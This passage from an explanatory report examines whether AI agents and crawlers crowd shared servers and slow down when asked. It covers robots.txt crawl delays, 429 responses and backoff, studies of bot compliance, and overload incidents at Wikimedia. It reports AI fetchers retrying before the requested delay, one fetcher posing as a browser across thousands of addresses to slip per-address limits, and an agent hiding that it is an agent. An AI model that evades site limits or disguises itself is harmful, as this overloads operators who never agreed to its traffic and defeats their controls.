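A more serious problem is that small changes in wording alter the results. One sentence changed the traffic on the two roads, a personality changed the rate of overload, and the layout of a status report determined whether agents tried a server. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents moved around a circle after reading a description of one another's positions. GPT-5.4-mini agents synchronized when they read a numerical summary but not when they read a table of the full distribution.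 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents mostly did the opposite. Results can also change when the prompt stays the same. In the server experiment, without the success record, Luna sent between 27% and 52% of its requests to A, depending on the data collection. Percentages from these games therefore poorly predict what deployed agents will do.

The games also leave out things that make crowding less harmful. Many real services let a program try again. In the server experiment, one extra round was enough for Luna and Haiku to finish every job they could have finished, even though they crowded onto A at first. Ezaki and colleagues note that engineers already add random delays to retries and limit test requests while a failed service recovers. An agent that reaches a service through such software may never face the choice in the game.

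In other respects, small games may understate the danger. Mori and Johnson give a formula for how correlated choices affect total demand. If *N* agents are equally likely to make a request and any two agents' choices have correlation *ρ*, the variance of demand is 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be with independent choices. If 100 agents each make a request half the time and choose independently, demand typically varies by about 5 requests either side of 50. With a correlation of 0.1, it varies by more than 16. With four agents, the same correlation would increase the variation by only 14%.

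An operator cannot assume that using several companies' models will remove this correlation. In the identifier experiment, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier more than 90% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance. Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups, and agreement could be lower in ordinary use because they chose the identifiers to reveal such rules.

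## Whether crawlers and AI agents slow down when asked

Websites routinely set explicit speed limits that AI agents could gain by breaking, which laboratory games have seldom done. A crawler, a program that follows links and downloads pages in bulk, can request pages much faster than most site owners would like, and so can an AI agent looking something up for a user. TCP's congestion control does not solve this problem, because the shortage is often in the server's processor or database rather than the network link.

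### What a server can ask for

The oldest way to ask a crawler to slow down is a line in robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells automated visitors what they may read. With "Crawl-delay: 30", the owner asks a crawler to wait 30 seconds between pages. Many sites use the line, but the IETF left it out of the robots.txt standard it published in 2022, and Google says its crawler does not support it. The delay is also fixed, so a crawler that obeys it can read only 2,880 pages a day, even if the site is idle all night.

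A server can also react to overload as it happens. In HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use, status code 429 means that the client has sent too many requests, and 503 means that the service is temporarily unavailable. Either response can include a Retry-After header, which gives the time to wait. A 429 response partly enforces the limit, because the server withholds the page, and only the waiting is voluntary. A client that asks again immediately will probably be refused again, but the server still has to do some work to refuse it.

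Neither signal warns a client that it is approaching a limit. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) proposes two headers that would. One describes the server's policy, such as 100 requests a minute, and the other reports how much of the allowance is left. A client with 20 requests left and 40 seconds to go could send one every two seconds instead of using them all up and waiting. ECN marks give TCP senders a similar early warning. In *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, Pardue judged the design of an earlier version to be sound but rated the document "Not Ready", mainly because of many small problems. The next version, from May 2026, was still a draft.

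### Waiting longer after each refusal

If the server doesn't specify a waiting time, well-behaved clients use exponential backoff, which doubles the delay after each failed attempt. They also randomize the delay so that clients refused at the same moment don't all retry at once.

Suppose a server can answer ten requests per second and has just refused 100 clients. In one case, every client waits exactly 1 second before its first retry, then 2, 4 and 8. In the other, each client picks a random delay between zero and those same limits. If each round of retries begins when the last one ends, the number of clients still waiting falls roughly like this:

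| Retry | Longest delay | Still waiting, fixed delays | Still waiting, random delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 2 seconds | 80 | 70 |
| 3 | 4 seconds | 70 | 30 |
| 4 | 8 seconds | 60 | 0 |

With fixed delays, the clients all arrive at once in each round. The server answers ten and is then idle until the next round. Random delays spread the second round over two seconds, enough time to answer 20 clients, and the third over four seconds, enough for 40.

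TCP similarly doubles its timer each time the same packet times out. But after an ordinary loss, AIMD slows the whole connection and lets it speed up again only gradually, whereas plain backoff delays only the request that failed. A client with fifty requests open can hold one back while continuing the other forty-nine, and it can return to full speed as soon as a retry succeeds. Backoff therefore helps a server through a brief overload, but it does not steer clients towards equal shares as AIMD does.

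### Crawlers and the thirty-second delay

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers obey a crawl delay. The researchers, at Duke University, recorded visits by 130 self-declared bots to 36 of the university's websites. On one busy site, they also changed the robots.txt file every two weeks. The first version had almost no restrictions, the second asked for a 30-second delay, the third limited most bots to one part of the site, and the fourth banned most bots from the whole site. In each two-week period, the site had about 111,000 to 119,000 visits from all sources, including visits from 75 to 87 recognised bots.

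The compliance score for the delay is the share of gaps between a visitor's requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two files, it is the share of requests for permitted pages. The table shows some of the categories.

| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One part only | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants, which fetch pages for a user | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
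| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Search-marketing crawlers | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| AI data scrapers, which collect training text | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Browsers run by scripts, without a window | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average, all bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots obey the crawl delay most often and comply less as the rules get stricter. But many bots were already leaving 30-second gaps before the site asked for them, so a high score for the delay does not show that a bot slowed down. Kim and colleagues therefore compared each bot's score with its score under the first robots.txt file, before the site asked for a delay. Of the 27 bots they list, only six left long gaps significantly more often once asked. One of the six, BrightEdge, never downloaded robots.txt during the delay test, so its improvement may have been a coincidence. ChatGPT-User, which fetches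 pages for people using ChatGPT, scored 91% during the test but had scored slightly higher before it.

Among the AI companies' bots, GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, showed the clearest change. It scored 63% for the delay, well above its earlier level. ClaudeBot, Anthropic's equivalent, fully obeyed both of the stricter files but scored only 48% for the delay, the mildest rule, with no significant change from its earlier level.

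The scoring also favours crawlers that use many addresses. Kim and colleagues measured the gaps between requests separately for each internet address and counted an address that visited only once as fully compliant. A crawler with 100 addresses, each requesting a page every 30 seconds, would send more than three requests per second and still score 100%. A sender can get around a fair queue in the same way, by splitting a transfer into many flows.

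Other features of the study could have raised or lowered the scores. Some visitors probably gave a well-known crawler's name falsely, and Kim and colleagues found signs of this for 18 bots, though mostly in small numbers. The university also filtered out some suspicious visitors before they reached the site, so the worst offenders may be missing from the data. The experiment is better evidence that some crawlers respond to robots.txt than that most slow down when asked.

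### AI search services in late 2026

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested what AI search services do when a server refuses them. Between September and November 2026, they asked services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI questions about pages on two servers they ran themselves. A tag in each page's address showed which service had sent a request, even if the request did not identify itself. In one test, the server refused the page and asked for a wait of ten seconds. It received the following requests per question:

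| Service | After a 503 | After a 429 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3–4, some before the ten seconds were up | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 5–7, overlapping | 5–7, overlapping |

Chen and colleagues report that no service acted on Retry-After, since none waited ten seconds and then tried again. This is accurate but groups together very different behaviour. A client that gives up after one refusal adds no further load, and Retry-After does not require it to try again. Only OpenAI clearly disregarded the requested delay, by retrying early after a 503. xAI's fetcher, the program that downloads pages for its models, sent several overlapping requests even when a page loaded normally, so the refusal made no visible difference.

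Anthropic's and OpenAI's fetchers also left a failed page alone for much longer than the server had specified. After a 503, OpenAI's service did not request the page again for about 25 minutes, and Anthropic's had not requested it again after about 11 hours. This seems to be because the services store failures as well as successful pages. Storing failures reduces the load on the server, but the services may tell users that a page is broken long after its owner has fixed it.

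xAI's fetcher would also be hard to limit. It made 8,286 requests from 7,774 addresses and presented itself as an ordinary browser. A server that allows each address a certain number of requests would treat nearly every one as a new visitor. The security company DataDome had already reported that Grok, xAI's assistant, impersonated browsers. DataDome sells bot detection and so has an interest in such findings, which makes independent confirmation by university researchers more valuable.

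In the 2026 study, only Anthropic's fetcher downloaded robots.txt. OpenAI says that the file's rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each visit. In the 2025 experiment, ChatGPT-User requested only robots.txt after the site banned it. The two results are not directly comparable, because the servers in the 2026 study allowed all crawlers and there was no ban to break. But a fetcher that never downloads robots.txt cannot learn about a ban from it.

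These tests covered one model per company and usually only a few runs of each condition. The servers also had new, unknown addresses, and companies may treat established sites more carefully.

### What site operators report

Operators of large free databases now enforce limits on crawlers instead of just asking them to slow down. Wikipedia's operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, complained in slides for a research group of the Internet Research Task Force (which works alongside the IETF) that some crawlers ignored robots.txt and got round rate limits. It added that large companies do not always know what their crawlers are doing, and that several teams in one company may download the same data. Some of the excess traffic may therefore be unplanned, like the unfairness that surprised the operators in the Prudentia tests.

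In March 2026, Wikimedia announced limits for all its public APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Add support for new global API limits*, 2026). Ten days later, a message on its technical mailing list reported that the first limits were in force, for anonymous bots and logged-out browsers (Wikitech-l, 2026). Crossref, which maintains records of scholarly publications, tightened its limits in July. Its *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) explains that the change would affect a small number of users who sent many complex requests from multiple addresses.

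These decisions show that voluntary restraint had not protected the operators well enough. They do not show what proportion of clients had ignored a request to slow down, because many clients can together overload a server even if each keeps within the rules. Wikimedia also has some financial interest in discouraging heavy free use, because it sells high-volume access to companies through Wikimedia Enterprise.

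The most widely quoted traffic figures come from companies with a stronger interest in the results. Cloudflare reported that page fetches triggered by people's questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. It sells bot-blocking tools, which customers are more likely to buy if AI traffic worries them. The growth is plausible, since many more people now use AI search, but it measures demand and doesn't show whether AI agents slow down when asked.

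### Who decides whether an agent waits

Most computers run the congestion control that came with their operating system. But there is no common default for waiting after a 429 response, because each program, or a library it uses, has to provide its own rule.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's official Python libraries for calling their models retried a failed request up to twice by default, including after a 429. They waited for the time given in Retry-After if it was a minute or less. Otherwise they waited about half a second before the first retry and about a second before the next, with some random variation. These defaults limit the load that retries put on a server, but they apply to calls to the companies' own servers, which enforce limits on every account anyway, and don't determine how an agent makes requests to other websites.

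General web libraries usually let the programmer decide whether to slow down when asked. Requests, a popular Python library, passes a 429 ("Too Many Requests") to the program like any other response and does not retry unless the programmer sets this up. In the 2025 experiment, programs that identified themselves as Requests left a 30-second gap 46% of the time. For Axios, a similar library for JavaScript, the figure was 6%. Each figure combines many unrelated programs, so it reflects their programmers' choices more than the library itself. Scrapy, a framework for writing crawlers, makes compliance easier because projects created from its template obey robots.txt until someone changes a setting.

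With an AI search service, the company that runs the fetcher chooses the rule for all its customers. Chen and colleagues happened to see one such choice take effect. Until 15 October 2026, Anthropic's fetcher ignored a header that marks a page as not to be stored. From 17 October, it fetched pages with that header afresh for every question, although the researchers had changed nothing. The company's choice is the closest parallel to an operating system's default stack, because one update can change the behaviour of a very large number of agents.

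An agent that writes and runs its own code can bypass the fetcher. If a coding agent needs 5,000 records from a website, it may write a script to download them and decide whether the script should pause. The operating system still applies TCP's congestion control to the script's packets, but nothing makes the script wait after a 429. The agent's instructions, its training and the programs it has learned from could all affect what it writes. The tests of search services do not measure this, because Chen and colleagues could not observe from outside how a service decided to stop or try again.

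### Agents that overloaded a site

Two incidents reported in autumn 2026 involved agents that sent very large numbers of requests. Wikimedia said that agents it linked to OpenAI had made millions of automated requests to its public APIs and crawled millions of pages, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). The agents also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a service for searching Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. Wikimedia thought that this activity might have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May. The headline of Europa Press' *Wikimedia denuncia actividad no autorizada de agentes de OpenAI* (2026) mentions the outage but not the uncertainty about its cause.

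Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times while working on their tasks.

Both cases show that agents can burden a site whose owner never agreed to take part in their work. But neither report mentions agents receiving a rate limit and ignoring it. The agents may have met no limit, or the software around them may have retried automatically. Establishing that an agent knowingly ignored a limit would require both the server's record of its refusals and the agent's record of what it did next, which the company running the agent usually holds. There is little public evidence that agents knowingly disregard rate limits to finish a task, partly because few outsiders can obtain both records.

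### Whether restrained agents lose out

Even if today's agents wait when asked, competition could discourage their owners from keeping them that way. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, make this argument in a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. It concerns agents from different organisations that share a resource:

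1. Each agent gets more of its own work done by using more of the resource.
2. The agents meet repeatedly, and the results favour strategies that extract more, whether or not the agents' owners approve of them.
3. An organisation whose agents hold back "is quickly out-extracted by counterparties that do not".
4. Voluntary restraint therefore fails, and whoever runs the shared system has to enforce limits, for example with quotas, prices or automatic throttling.

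This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it resembles Nagle's in 1985, with organisations in place of computers. As evidence of the general danger of over-use, Reid and colleagues cite the GovSim experiments, in which groups of agents exhausted a simulated fishery. But those agents did not belong to rival organisations, and most groups failed without any restrained agent losing out to a greedy one. In another of their examples, a team of agents uses up a daily allowance of API credit, but those agents all work for one organisation, which could give each its own quota.

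Faster crawling helps a company only if it needs the extra pages and the site continues to serve them, so a crawler that extracts more does not necessarily win. A search service that answers from a stored copy of a page may gain nothing by fetching the page again. A site can also reward restraint. The Wikimedia Foundation bases its API limits on the privileges of a client's account, so a registered bot in good standing can get more than an anonymous one that sends requests as fast as possible.

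Repeated contact can also encourage cooperation, as in the unspoken truce that Philip and colleagues describe among large Internet companies. According to the framework, people have sustained shared resources for long periods with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with each offence. But these methods rely on enforcement, so their success supports the framework's main recommendation.

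The argument is most convincing where a server cannot tell its clients apart. A client that spreads its requests over thousands of addresses keeps whatever it gains by sending them faster and has no reputation to lose. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) therefore proposes that agents identify themselves and that sites, in return, slow their requests instead of blocking them. Anonymous agents would get a basic rate, and an agent acting for a subscriber would get that subscriber's access.

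At present, an agent that identifies itself risks losing access altogether, while one that poses as a browser often gets the page. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid the identification that would let sites reward restraint. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that one large network's default for new sites is now to block bots it classifies as agents on pages with advertisements. It also describes a retailer's dispute with the developer of a shopping agent that did not identify itself as an agent. The retailer won a preliminary order against the agent, but a US appeals court set it aside in August 2026.
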